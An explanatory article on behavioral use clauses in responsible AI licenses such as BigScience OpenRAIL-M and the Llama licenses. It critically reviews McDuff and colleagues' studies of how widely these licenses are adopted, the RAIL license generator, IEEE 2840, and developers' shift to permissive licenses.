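# Standardizing Behavioral Use Clauses in Responsible AI Licenses

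## What is a behavioral use clause, and how do responsible AI licenses differ?

A behavioral use clause is a license term that forbids a particular use of an AI model or allows it only under a certain condition. For example, a developer might ban the use of a language model for harassment, or permit machine-written posts only if they are labeled. Such clauses can also cover training data, source code or a finished application. In *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) call any license that contains these clauses a responsible AI license. They argue that the clauses, which now vary from license to license, need a common standard.

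Behavioral use clauses matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but a developer who has published the weights usually can't, and must rely on the license terms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models that people call open source are more accurately called open-weight. It gives Meta's Llama models as an example, because they come with restrictive license terms and without their training code.

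### What a license does

Copyright law gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A license is an agreement in which the owner lets others do some of those things. According to *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), a license must at least identify a licensor who holds the rights and a licensee who receives permission, describe the property, and state the restrictions. Commercial software vendors have long restricted how customers use their programs, for example by limiting them to internal use or to certain countries. A customer who ignores such a limit risks a claim for breach of contract, infringement, or both.

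Permissive licenses, the usual choice for sharing code and models, have almost no restrictions. The *MIT License*, as published in SPDX's widely used catalog, lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction" as long as every copy keeps the copyright and permission notices. Apache 2.0 is longer but similarly permissive about use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, concede that Apache does not expressly rule out limits on use. But it grants broad rights unconditionally, requires no act of acceptance from the user, and gives a complete list of the conditions on redistribution, which leaves no place for a developer to add a restriction such as a ban on surveillance.

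Open source rules deliberately leave use unrestricted. Criterion 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bars licenses from restricting any field of endeavor, giving business and genetic research as examples. Its stated purpose is to prevent "license traps" that would keep commercial users out. Even the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms, doesn't limit what the program is used for. A license with a behavioral use clause therefore cannot be open source by the Initiative's definition. Promoters of these clauses accept this, and critics cite it as an objection.

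### Release without limits, or not at all

Contractor and colleagues, who first circulated their paper as a preprint in 2020, started from the problem that AI models can be used for purposes far from those their developers intended. The same image-recognition architecture, trained on different pictures, can identify faces, find cancerous regions in a mammogram, or detect people from an unmanned vehicle. A developer who worried about this could either publish the model and give up control over its use, or withhold it.

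When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, it released only a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It then offered GPT-3 only through its own cloud service. This protects against some misuse, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the model or building freely on it. Few of them could afford to make their own, since GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million to train.

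Outsiders could not enforce ethical guidelines, and legislation was slow, so Contractor and colleagues proposed turning the guidelines into license terms. They knew of a bad precedent in the license for JSON, a common data format, which adds one line to an otherwise permissive text: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." They observed that most users can convince themselves they are not doing evil, so a usable clause has to name the conduct it prohibits.

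They drafted example clauses from two kinds of document. The first was the Montreal Declaration, a statement of AI ethics principles. Its principle against spreading lies and propaganda became a clause that forbids the licensee from using the technology to enable their spread, and requires countermeasures, including human agents, if the licensee discovers that this is happening by accident. The second was the AI FactSheet, a form on which developers record how they tested a model and where it fails. One FactSheet described a weather model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and performed very badly elsewhere, so the matching clause forbids using it for forecasts outside that region. Another described an image captioner that always produces an answer, even for objects that weren't in its training data, so the clause forbids using it to identify things for people with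 impaired vision.

The weather clause prohibits people from relying on a model where it does not work, even if they mean no harm. The developer usually knows where that is, which seems to be the best reason to put such terms in a license rather than a statute. McDuff and colleagues make the same case with machine translation. A high error rate may not matter in recreational use but can be dangerous in a medical or legal document, and it is hard to draw that line for each model in a general law.

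### One license, step by step

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration on large language models, wrote BigScience OpenRAIL-M, the license that many later ones copy. The license, dated August 18, 2022, adapts an earlier version drafted for BLOOM, BigScience's own multilingual language model, so that anyone can apply it to any model.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 of the license grant copyright and patent licenses that are worldwide, perpetual and free of charge. The user may copy the model, modify it, distribute it and build products on it. The drafters took this part from permissive open-source licenses, and it differs little from Apache. But the copyright grant is "subject to the terms and conditions of this License", and paragraph 5 makes the list in Attachment A, at the back of the license, one of those conditions.

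Attachment A contains 13 prohibited uses. They include breaking any applicable law, exploiting minors, harassment, impersonating people without their consent, discrimination, and fully automated decisions that adversely affect someone's legal rights. One covers output meant for use in law enforcement, courts, immigration or asylum, such as predicting that a person will commit fraud. Item (l) is one of the shortest:

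> To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation

The clause forbids using the model in a chatbot that tells a patient what a rash might be, or in a program that explains a blood test. On a plain reading, it does not forbid software that writes a clinic's appointment reminders, because a reminder is neither advice nor interpretation. The clause has no exception for accurate advice, or for advice that a doctor checks before the patient sees it, so a physician who drafts an opinion with the model appears to be in breach.

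Other items are narrower because they depend on intent. The disinformation item applies only to verifiably false content that someone spreads in order to harm others, so it doesn't cover a novelist's invented news report or an honest mistake. The discrimination items are broader and cover uses that have a discriminatory effect, even if no one intended it. Still others allow a use on a condition, such as publishing machine-generated text with a clear notice that it is machine-generated.

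Even that mild condition drew a complaint in yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where a commenter objected that the equivalent clause in the BLOOM license affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In such cases, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an explanation by people who worked on the license, advises users to write to the licensor for individual permission.

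Finally, paragraph 4 requires anyone who distributes the model, modified or not, to include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the next user, and to give that user notice of the restrictions and a copy of the license. Redistributors can otherwise set their own terms and prices. In an example from the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model for a commercial chatbot can sell the chatbot under an ordinary commercial license, as long as that license contains the restrictions. The restrictions also bind the company's customers, who are downstream users, meaning people who got the model from someone other than its original developer.

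The definitions make this duty broad. "Distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service. "Derivatives" include a new model trained on the original's output to perform similarly (distillation), even if it contains none of the original weights. The use restrictions do not cover the accompanying source code, however. The mechanism resembles the GPL's, but it passes on a list of forbidden uses instead of a duty to share. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, adds that each redistributor also becomes a licensor, who can enforce the list but does not have to.

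### RAIL, OpenRAIL and the letters at the end

The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) Initiative is a volunteer group that has promoted these licenses since 2019. Its naming scheme grew out of confusion over BLOOM, which was released under a "RAIL" license. People kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute it. They were, but Meta had recently released models, including the language model OPT, under terms that also restricted behavior but permitted only research, and a single label could not distinguish the two kinds of license.

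The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that restricts certain uses and requires everyone downstream to keep at least those restrictions. The licensor may add other limits, including a ban on commercial use. A RAIL is called "Open" if it offers the material free of charge and lets recipients relicense it, and anything they make from it, on any terms that keep the use restrictions.

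Research-only licenses are thus RAILs but not OpenRAILs. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses*, for authors of scientific papers, include both an AIPubs OpenRAIL-M and an AIPubs Research-Use RAIL-M. In an example from The Turing Way, a guide to research practice, a researcher whose laboratory allows sharing only for non-commercial research uses a RAIL-M rather than an OpenRAIL-M.

A suffix shows what the restrictions apply to: D for data, A for an application or hosted service, M for a model, and S for source code. Letters combine in that order, so a RAIL-MS covers a model and its source code but not the training data. This distinction is useful because a developer may want to restrict a model while leaving its code under an Apache license.

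Readers cannot tell from a license's name which uses it forbids. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was released under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, an adaptation of the BigScience license. According to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, the adaptation drops two of the 13 items on the BigScience list, those on labeling machine-generated content and on impersonation. These are odd omissions for an image generator's license, since the BigScience list gives deepfakes as its example of impersonation. Another variant, OpenRAIL++-M, is a template with a blank list for the licensor to fill in.

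### The Llama 2 license

Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight language model, in July 2023 under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. This is a responsible AI license because it incorporates an acceptable use policy, which is a developer's list of prohibited uses. Alibaba instead publishes the acceptable use policy for its Qwen models separately from their licenses, which are mostly Apache, and Chae and colleagues see a potential legal conflict between the policy and those licenses.

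Meta's list overlaps with BigScience's but goes further in places, naming military uses, weapons, malware, spam, fake reviews and the operation of critical infrastructure. It is looser on medicine. It forbids the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of professions, including medicine, so the physician who would breach the BigScience license by drafting an opinion could probably draft one with Llama 2 without breaching Meta's license.

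The larger difference is that the Llama 2 license has two commercial conditions that an OpenRAIL would not contain. The better known applies to licensees whose products or services, together with those of their affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. They have no rights under the agreement unless Meta grants them a separate license, which it may refuse at its sole discretion. That month was June 2023 (Fortune, 2023), so a company that passed 700 million users later would not lose its rights to Llama 2. The other condition forbids using the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. This restricts a use, but it looks designed to protect Meta from competitors rather than the public from harm.

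McDuff and colleagues describe both of these Llama 2 license terms loosely. They write that the threshold counts monthly users of the model, but it counts users of the licensee's own products. They also write that the license prohibits everything except creating a derivative of Llama 2 on the same terms. The license contains no such ban, and most companies can use the model commercially without asking permission.

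Meta's later *Llama 3.2 Community License* no longer has the clause on improving other models. It keeps the 700 million threshold, now measured at Llama 3.2's release. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also keeps the threshold.

### The case for a standard

Contractor and colleagues warned in 2022 that if every developer customized its own license, users would be confused and would often need to consult lawyers. In 2024, Daniel McDuff of the University of Washington and eleven co-authors, including Contractor, addressed this problem in a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They are not neutral, since five of the twelve list the RAIL Initiative as an affiliation and Contractor chairs it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*. They call for "standardized customization", in which developers assemble licenses from a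 shared catalog of clauses, with a fixed core, optional additions for fields such as medicine, and software to help them choose. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) also called for tools that track whether people follow the clauses.

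## What did the 2024 study find, and do its numbers still hold?

To support their call for a standard, McDuff and colleagues counted licenses on Hugging Face, compared the clauses in eight licenses, and interviewed four people who had released projects under such licenses. The count is the most outdated part. In January 2024, 24.0% of the licensed models on Hugging Face had a RAIL. By 2025, the number of these models had nearly doubled, but their share had fallen to 12.1% because other licenses spread faster.

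### The count of licenses

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can pick a license from a list, and the choice appears as a tag on the model's page, or repository. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues collected these tags from the 174,163 repositories that had one. Apache was the most common license at 38.1%, followed by RAILs at 24.0% (41,700 repositories), MIT at 17.5%, and the Creative Commons licenses, which people mostly use for text and images, at 7.5%.

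RAILs had spread quickly. In September 2022, 209 repositories had one, or 1% of those with a license. The share reached 10% in January 2023 (4,035 repositories) and more than doubled over the following year. These percentages exclude repositories without a license tag, so they overstate how common RAILs were across Hugging Face. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), OpenRAILs covered 0.54% of all model repositories on the site in late September 2022, about half the share McDuff and colleagues give for that month.

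In another respect, the 24.0% is too low because it covers only the RAIL family. A chart in the paper lists the Llama 2 license separately, with 3,566 repositories. Adding these brings the total for responsible AI licenses to 45,266 repositories, or 26.0%. Even this is probably an undercount, because the chart's "other" categories may include more custom licenses with behavioral use clauses.

RAILs did less well by downloads, coming fourth behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. Some of the most popular models did not use them.

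Much of the growth in repositories probably came from a single model, Stable Diffusion, which was released in August 2022 under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. Its users then shared thousands of modified versions, many of them small add-on files that teach the model a new art style. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models, the type of image generator that Stable Diffusion made popular, went from under 1% of Hugging Face downloads to 20% in about a year. Anyone who shares a modified Stable Diffusion has to pass on its use restrictions. If one developer chooses a RAIL and a thousand hobbyists publish modified versions under the same license, the count goes up by 1,001.

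McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that derivative projects helped drive adoption of RAILs, which they found most often on text-to-image models. A later set of slides, the Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), lists how many models had each RAIL tag on June 12, 2025. Of 77,022 models, 28,613 (37%) had the tag for CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, Stable Diffusion's license. Another 37,240 had a general OpenRAIL tag that doesn't identify the exact license, so Stable Diffusion's real share could be much larger. The original BLOOM license and BigScience OpenRAIL-M together had only 3,499.

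This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. McDuff and colleagues take the rapid rise as a sign that developers find existing open-source licenses too weak for capable models. That may well be true of the people who chose the licenses for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. But a hobbyist who kept the license on a modified Stable Diffusion was following its terms, so keeping it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen freely.

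### The comparison of clauses

To compare the licenses, two members of the team separately labeled each clause by the use it restricts and grouped the labels into broader categories. They then matched these to two frameworks for AI risks and harms, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They reduced 77 clauses to 22 types. Nearly all the clauses prohibit a use, though some have exceptions.

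The preprint *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) covered seven licenses and reported totals of 77 clauses and 22 types. The conference version added the license for DBRX, a language model from Databricks, but kept those totals. It still gives the number of licenses as seven, although it names eight and its table has eight columns. It is therefore unclear whether the 77 clauses include any from DBRX.

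The table shows how many of the eight licenses contain each type:

| Licenses (of 8) | Restricted uses |
|---|---|
| 7 | Breaking the law; defaming or harassing people; exploiting minors; publishing machine-generated content without saying so |
| 6 | Discrimination; disinformation; fully automated decisions about legal obligations; harmful use of personal information; bullying, threats and abuse |
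| 5 | Law enforcement, justice, immigration and asylum; imitating a real person without consent |
| 4 | Medical advice; exploiting vulnerable people |
| 2 | Building weapons; military surveillance; real-time biometric identification by police; malware |
| 1 | Deploying weapons; inferring sensitive personal information; activities that risk death or injury (two types); hiding an AI system's known dangers |

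No type of restriction appears in all eight licenses. The licenses overlap most in restricting conduct that few people would defend, much of it already illegal. They overlap less on medicine and the military, where the same use can be legitimate or harmful depending on who does it. This pattern fits the paper's proposal of a fixed core with optional additions by field.

But the agreement may partly come from copying. Many later licenses borrow from BigScience's list, and in 2025 McDuff and colleagues compared the wording of a later group of licenses and found that some contained almost identical language. Eight licenses that draw on the same source are weaker evidence of a consensus than eight written independently.

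The table also has no column for CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the Stable Diffusion license, even though McDuff and colleagues say they categorized clauses from the most heavily used license types. As a result, the clause on labeling machine-generated content looks nearly universal in the table, but that license, which covered tens of thousands of models, doesn't include it.

The number 22 is also less exact than it looks. Harassment appears in two types, once with defamation and once with bullying, and the two types on death and injury are nearly the same. The medical type bans unaccredited systems, with exceptions for supervised research and professional oversight. BigScience's clause on medical advice has neither exception. A reader relying on the table could conclude that two licenses have the same rule for a hospital's software when only one of them permits it.

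A second pair of coders might have divided these types differently, and McDuff and colleagues don't report how often their two coders agreed. Agreement can be measured for this kind of text. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people label 16 AI licenses against 23 legal terms and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their terms concern what a license permits, forbids or requires, so the result doesn't validate McDuff and colleagues' 22 types.

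### The interviews

Each interview lasted 30 minutes. The four participants had 8 to 30 years of experience in AI. Two were chief executives of startups, one was a research scientist and one was an AI director. Three worked in the United States and one in France. All had released a project under a responsible AI license in the previous two years, and the projects included language and code models, robotics and computer vision software.

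People who wanted to share their work often worried about what others would do with it. Existing open-source licenses did not address that worry, and some did not suit datasets. A roboticist wanted a term prohibiting the physical destruction of people or property, which other licenses lacked.

Writing a license was hard, though. One participant said it was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. Another decided against modifying an existing license because people would struggle to tell "license A and B" apart. Participants liked the idea of a template, or of a questionnaire that generates the agreement as the developer ticks boxes.

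These answers closely fit the proposal for standardized customization, but all four interviewees had already adopted a responsible AI license, so the interviews can't show why other developers declined. Someone who chose Apache might have thought use restrictions were unenforceable, feared they would drive away corporate customers, or never considered them. A standard would help developers who are put off by drafting the clauses, but it would do little to persuade those who think the clauses don't work.

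The paper's main argument is that a growing variety of licenses will confuse users, yet McDuff and colleagues interviewed only people who issue licenses. They also asked what participants thought the restrictions would achieve, but the published findings include no answers to that question.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of confusion. They read 171 discussions about licenses on the Hugging Face pages of AI models and found that 21.1% were requests to clarify the terms, such as whether commercial use was allowed. On GitHub, where programmers share code, the figure was 3.6% of 337 discussions. Half of the discussions about models were still open when collected, compared with 12% of those about code. People seem to find model licenses harder to understand than code licenses, but differences between behavioral use clauses may not be the cause, since a question about commercial use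 could arise with many kinds of license.

### What later counts found

In 2025, McDuff and colleagues repeated the count in a study that also examined 308 licenses people had made with an online generator. They looked at 1.7 million repositories, almost 650,000 of which had a license. RAILs covered 12.1% and open-source licenses (Apache, MIT, BSD and GPL) covered 61.5%.

These must be percentages of the 650,000 licensed repositories, although the paper doesn't define the base. If they were percentages of all 1.7 million repositories, more than a million would have open-source licenses, but only 650,000 had any license. The 12.1% with RAILs is therefore about 79,000 repositories. That is almost 1.9 times the earlier 41,700, while the number of licensed repositories grew to 3.7 times its earlier level.

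It is less clear whether the 12.1% includes Llama-type licenses. The 2025 paper names Llama and Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, among the prominent users of RAILs, and says in a footnote that it does not distinguish between RAILs and other licenses with behavioral use clauses. But the 77,022 models that the Critical Science Reading Group listed in June 2025 all had tags from the RAIL family, and none had a Llama or Gemma license. That total is so close to 79,000 that the 12.1% probably leaves those licenses out too. If so, the share of all responsible AI licenses was higher than 12.1% by an unknown amount.

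McDuff and colleagues concluded that their results showed "increasing adoption", which is accurate for the number of RAIL repositories but misleading as a summary, because permissive licenses grew much faster. Between January 2024 and June 2025, Apache repositories increased 4.3-fold and MIT repositories 3.4-fold, while RAIL repositories increased 1.8-fold. RAILs accounted for roughly 28% of the increase in licensed repositories during 2023, but only about 8% of the increase between January 2024 and June 2025.

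The end of the Stable Diffusion boom is a likely reason. Image generators fell from 27.9% of downloads in 2023 to 23.0% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, while text generators rose from 11.0% to 20.3%. Newer image generators also use other licenses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator released under its developer's own license, had the most direct derivatives. Some developers, including DeepSeek, have also switched to permissive licenses for newer models.

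In repository counts, a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with millions of downloads, so it helps to look at popular models separately. Longpre and colleagues studied the 200 most-downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. People checked each model's details by hand. Models whose licenses had acceptable use policies received 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025.

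A caption in the same paper, however, describes licenses with acceptable use policies as the main replacement for "open use" licenses, which let people use a model freely. That doesn't fit the yearly figures since 2023, because the share of open use licenses was 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025. The caption could still be right for the whole period since 2020, which began before Stable Diffusion and Llama 2 existed.

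Chae and colleagues made the most recent of these counts in January 2026. Of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, they found that 106 (21.2%) had acceptable use policies. For 17.8% of the 500, the policy was part of a custom license, such as Llama's, DeepSeek's or a RAIL. The other 3.4% were Gemma models, which they classed as having a separate policy. Permissive licenses covered 61.4% of the 500, mostly Apache (223 models) and MIT (63).

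The 21.2% does not count Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the 500. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's usage policy because neither the model pages nor the licenses mention it. Counting these models would raise the total to 40.4%, but a policy that users never encounter is a poor example of a behavioral use clause.

These counts measure different things:

| Date | What the researchers counted | With behavioral use clauses | With permissive or open-source licenses | Source |
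|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 licensed repositories | 24.0% (RAIL); 26.0% with Llama 2 | 55.7% (Apache and MIT) | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 |
| 2025 | Almost 650,000 licensed repositories | 12.1% (RAIL) | 61.5% | McDuff and colleagues, 2025 |
| June 2025 | All 1,785,408 repositories, licensed or not | 4.3% (RAIL) | 22.0% (Apache and MIT) | Critical Science Reading Group |
| January to August 2025 | Downloads of popular models | 9.7% | 55.1% ("open use") | Longpre and colleagues |
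| January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | 21.2% | 61.4% | Chae and colleagues |

Only the 24.0% and 12.1% figures are close to comparable, and they show a falling share. Both measure the RAIL family's share of all licensed repositories. The 21.2% figure covers a few hundred popular models, includes Llama and Gemma, and counts each model once regardless of downloads, so it does not show a recovery. The yearly download figures show no growth since 2023 either.

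License choice also varies by type of developer. In a sample of 3,988 models that GitHub projects use, Wang and colleagues found Llama licenses and OpenRAIL++ more often on models from companies, while individuals favored CreativeML OpenRAIL-M and BigScience's RAIL. Individuals were also much more likely to give no license. A shared standard would have to suit both companies with lawyers and hobbyists who may not fill in the license field.

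*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the license information was missing.

Even when a model has a license tag, the tag may misstate the restrictions the model has inherited. Laufer and colleagues found that licenses tend to become more permissive as people fine-tune models, at times contrary to the original model's terms, and *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) reports a similar change when people build software on models. A model made from Llama 3 but tagged Apache may still be subject to Meta's restrictions. A count based on tags would include it among the permissively licensed models, and a user who reads only the tag would not learn about the restrictions.

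## What would standard clauses look like, and has the field adopted them?

McDuff and colleagues argue for standardizing behavioral use clauses because a growing variety of licenses confuses users and dilutes the licenses' impact. They say little about how variety dilutes impact, but unfamiliarity is probably a large part of the reason. A company's lawyers already know what Apache and MIT allow. If only one model uses a particular license, they have to study it from scratch, and some will tell their engineers to pick another model.

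A single list of clauses wouldn't work for everyone, and the paper's main example is medicine. If a research group applied BigScience's ban on medical advice and interpretation to a model for reading scans, the license would prohibit the model's intended use. The group needs a clause that permits supervised medical use, while the developer of a general chatbot may prefer the complete ban. Standardized customization would give both wording that other people already recognize.

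### When licenses meet

Suppose a company builds software that translates patients' messages with a model under BigScience OpenRAIL-M and drafts replies with Llama 2. The BigScience license forbids medical advice, even if a doctor checks it. Llama 2's license lets a licensed doctor give advice but bans military uses, which aren't on BigScience's list of restrictions. So a civilian clinic can't use the software for medical advice, and an army probably can't use it at all.

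McDuff and colleagues write that such a product will most likely have to follow the stricter set of restrictions. In this example neither set is stricter, so the product has to obey both. Each model the company adds can bring new bans without removing any old ones.

A developer who merges GPL code and an OpenRAIL-M model into a single work can run it privately but can't distribute it and comply with both licenses. The GPL forbids anyone who distributes a work based on GPL code to add restrictions, while OpenRAIL-M requires them to pass on its list of use restrictions. Keeping the model and the code separate, each under its own license, may avoid the conflict. But Chae and colleagues point out that what counts as a derivative work is much less clear for models than for software, since the candidates include fine-tuned models, models distilled from another model's output, and the output itself.

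McDuff and colleagues propose a license scanner that would read the licenses of the models and code a project depends on and show the developer which clauses apply. It could run as a service on GitHub or Hugging Face, or as a command-line program. Moming Duan, Qinbin Li and Bingsheng He published ModelGo, a similar tool for analyzing machine learning licenses, in 2024. Chae and colleagues credit them with guidelines for resolving the conflict between RAILs and the GPL.

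A scanner's accuracy depends on the license information it reads, which is often missing or wrong on Hugging Face. The license files are also inconsistent. McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025 that some are plain text or Markdown, others are Word documents, and many are just named "LICENSE". Standard clauses would help scanners because a program can match a known sentence far more reliably than it can interpret a new one.

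### The license generator

The 2024 paper also included a design for a license generator, similar to the online tool that helps people choose a Creative Commons license. The RAIL Initiative launched it on March 13, 2024. It works in three steps:

1. The developer picks a license type: an OpenRAIL, a plain RAIL, or a ResearchRAIL, which allows only research use.
2. The developer picks what to license: a model, source code, an application, or a combination.
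3. The generator inserts 10 mandatory clauses, and the developer can add any of 15 optional ones.

The mandatory clauses cover:

- discrimination
- law enforcement, justice and immigration
- disinformation
- imitating a real person without consent
- systems that talk to people without disclosing that they aren't human
- fully automated decisions about binding obligations
- automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, without disclosure and a chance to appeal
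- inferring personal information without consent
- medical advice from unaccredited systems
- weaponry and warfare

The developer then downloads the text and a QR code that links to it. Each license has its own identifier and lists the template version it was made from, so anyone can check where the wording came from. McDuff told VentureBeat that the process "takes a matter of minutes" for someone who knows which clauses they want. The 2024 design also mentioned licensing data, but the finished tool left it out, even though one of the four interviewees had complained that existing licenses didn't suit datasets.

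By May 16, 2025, people had generated 308 licenses, not counting those that were clearly tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. The most common type was the ResearchRAIL, which rules out commercial use as well as harmful use. McDuff and colleagues name nine projects with these licenses, including language models from the chipmaker AMD and a 3D model from the games company Roblox. They don't report how many of the 308 licenses were applied to a released project.

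Users chose each optional clause in 13% to 25% of licenses, which adds up to an average of about 2.8 optional clauses per license. McDuff and colleagues say that half of the users customized their clauses, so those users must have added five or six each on average, while the other half kept the mandatory list as it was. This is some support for standardized customization, since people used both the mandatory list alone and the optional clauses.

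The most popular optional clause, at 25%, forbids intentionally deceiving people. The least popular clauses cover activities that risk death or bodily harm. McDuff and colleagues suggest this is because people find it hard to imagine a text generator killing anyone. The wording may be another reason. One of these clauses forbids use "in connection with any activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm", which, read literally, includes driving a car, and one of the nine projects is a model for autonomous driving.

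### Is there a common core?

McDuff and colleagues conclude from their 2025 data that developers are converging on common sets of clauses. The license generator's mandatory clauses aren't evidence of this, since they appear in 100% of its licenses only because users can't remove them. No optional clause appears in more than 25% of the licenses, and the caption to the chart of these choices uses the word "heterogeneity".

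The mandatory list also doesn't follow common practice. This table sets the paper's 2024 comparison of eight licenses beside the generator:

| Restricted use | Licenses in 2024 (of 8) | In the generator | Share of generated licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | 7 | Optional | 23% |
| Defaming or harassing people | 7 | Optional | 24% |
| Publishing machine-generated content without saying so | 7 | Optional | 18% |
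| Exploiting minors | 7 | No separate clause | – |
| Discrimination | 6 | Mandatory | 100% |
| Disinformation | 6 | Mandatory | 100% |
| Medical advice from unaccredited systems | 4 | Mandatory | 100% |
| Inferring personal information | 1 | Mandatory | 100% |
| Deploying weapons | 1 | Mandatory, as "weaponry or warfare" | 100% |

None of the four most common restrictions is mandatory. One of them, on exploiting minors, has no clause of its own in the catalog, although the mandatory clause against exploiting people's vulnerabilities probably covers part of it. But a restriction on inferring personal information, which McDuff and colleagues found in only one license, is mandatory for everyone who uses the tool.

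There could be a good reason for this, since breaking the law is already illegal and a core list might do more good by covering conduct that the law misses. But McDuff and colleagues say they chose the mandatory clauses based on their analysis of existing licenses, and they don't explain how the analysis led to those choices. It is also odd that the fixed core includes a medical clause, since medicine was their example of a field that needs customization. The clause's exceptions for supervised use at least mean that a hospital could accept it. McDuff and colleagues concede that users' choices suggest the list may need revision.

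Their other evidence of convergence is shared wording, which they measure by counting the two-word sequences that appear in both of the licenses being compared. "To provide medical advice", for instance, contains three: "to provide", "provide medical" and "medical advice". Most of the licenses they compared overlap by at least 10% with at least one other.

This threshold is low, and meeting it is weak evidence that two clauses mean the same thing. All three of those sequences also appear in the generator's optional clause against providing medical advice without human validation. That clause permits medical advice that a human has validated, which BigScience's clause forbids. The measure can also miss similarity. As an example of similar restrictions, McDuff and colleagues quote BigScience's clause against defaming, disparaging or harassing others and Llama's clause against harassment, abuse,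 threats and bullying. The two clauses, as quoted, share no two-word sequence. A high overlap is good evidence that one drafter copied another, but a lawyer would still have to compare the exceptions.

### An official standard

In November 2024, the engineering association IEEE (2024) approved a formal standard for these licenses, IEEE 2840, the *Standard for Responsible AI Licensing*. The project began in September 2019, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024). The 19-page document went on sale on May 2, 2025.

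The standard's structure is close to what McDuff and colleagues asked for. According to its abstract (IEEE, 2025), it specifies the nature of the "required clauses" that every compliant license must include, and licensors may add "additional clauses". It also covers how a licensor defines a derivative work. Like the generator, it applies to applications, models and source code but not to data. It recommends but doesn't require putting "RAIL" in the license's name, with letters for the type of artifact.

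IEEE 2840 is a standard for people who write licenses, so a developer who wants finished text still needs a template or a lawyer. The PDF costs about 56 euros, while the Apache and MIT licenses are free to read. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the standard "could help" make licenses more coherent, but they did not report how many licenses follow it.

### Rival templates

Chae and colleagues rewrite Apache 2.0. They replace "Work" with "Model", add a definition of the model's output, and turn the notice file into a model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model. A new section 10 requires users to follow an attached acceptable use policy and lets the developer end the license of anyone who materially breaches it. That person must then stop using and distributing the model. Another new section specifies that the license grants no rights in the training data.

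Chae and colleagues use Meta's list for Llama 4 as the policy instead of drafting their own. A developer could swap in a different list, but the template has no catalog of clauses and no additions for medicine or robotics. This makes it simpler than the generator but less adaptable. The template also includes a condition unrelated to harm. Anyone who uses the model or its output to improve another model, and distributes the result, must put the original model's name at the start of the new model's name.

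Basing the template on Apache means that lawyers already know most of the text, but users may see the resemblance and wrongly assume that the license allows any use. The template also doesn't resolve the conflict with the GPL, because an attached use policy is a further restriction, just as BigScience's list is.

Duan and several co-authors also want licenses made for models. Their ICML 2025 position paper criticized current practice, and Chae and colleagues cite it for three problems: developers apply licenses that don't suit models, there are too many licenses, and they conflict with each other. An earlier paper by the group calls for "standardized and transparent model licensing". Researchers who share this goal are now developing several different standards.

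### What developers have done instead

Many large developers have abandoned behavioral use clauses. DeepSeek released its V3 language model under a license with use restrictions, then released R1 under the MIT license. The research institute AI2 first published Dolma, a dataset for training language models, under its own ImpACT license, which restricts use. It later switched to ODC-By, an open data license without such restrictions. McDuff and colleagues say this allowed AI2 to release its OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under the Apache license. They think developers care about how people use their models but hesitate to use clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

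In January 2026, Llama 4 and Gemma still had use policies. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported that by September, both Google and Meta had switched to the Apache license for open models. Older models keep their restrictions unless the companies relicense them. The switch is a serious setback for behavioral use clauses, because Llama and Gemma were two of the most prominent model families that had them.

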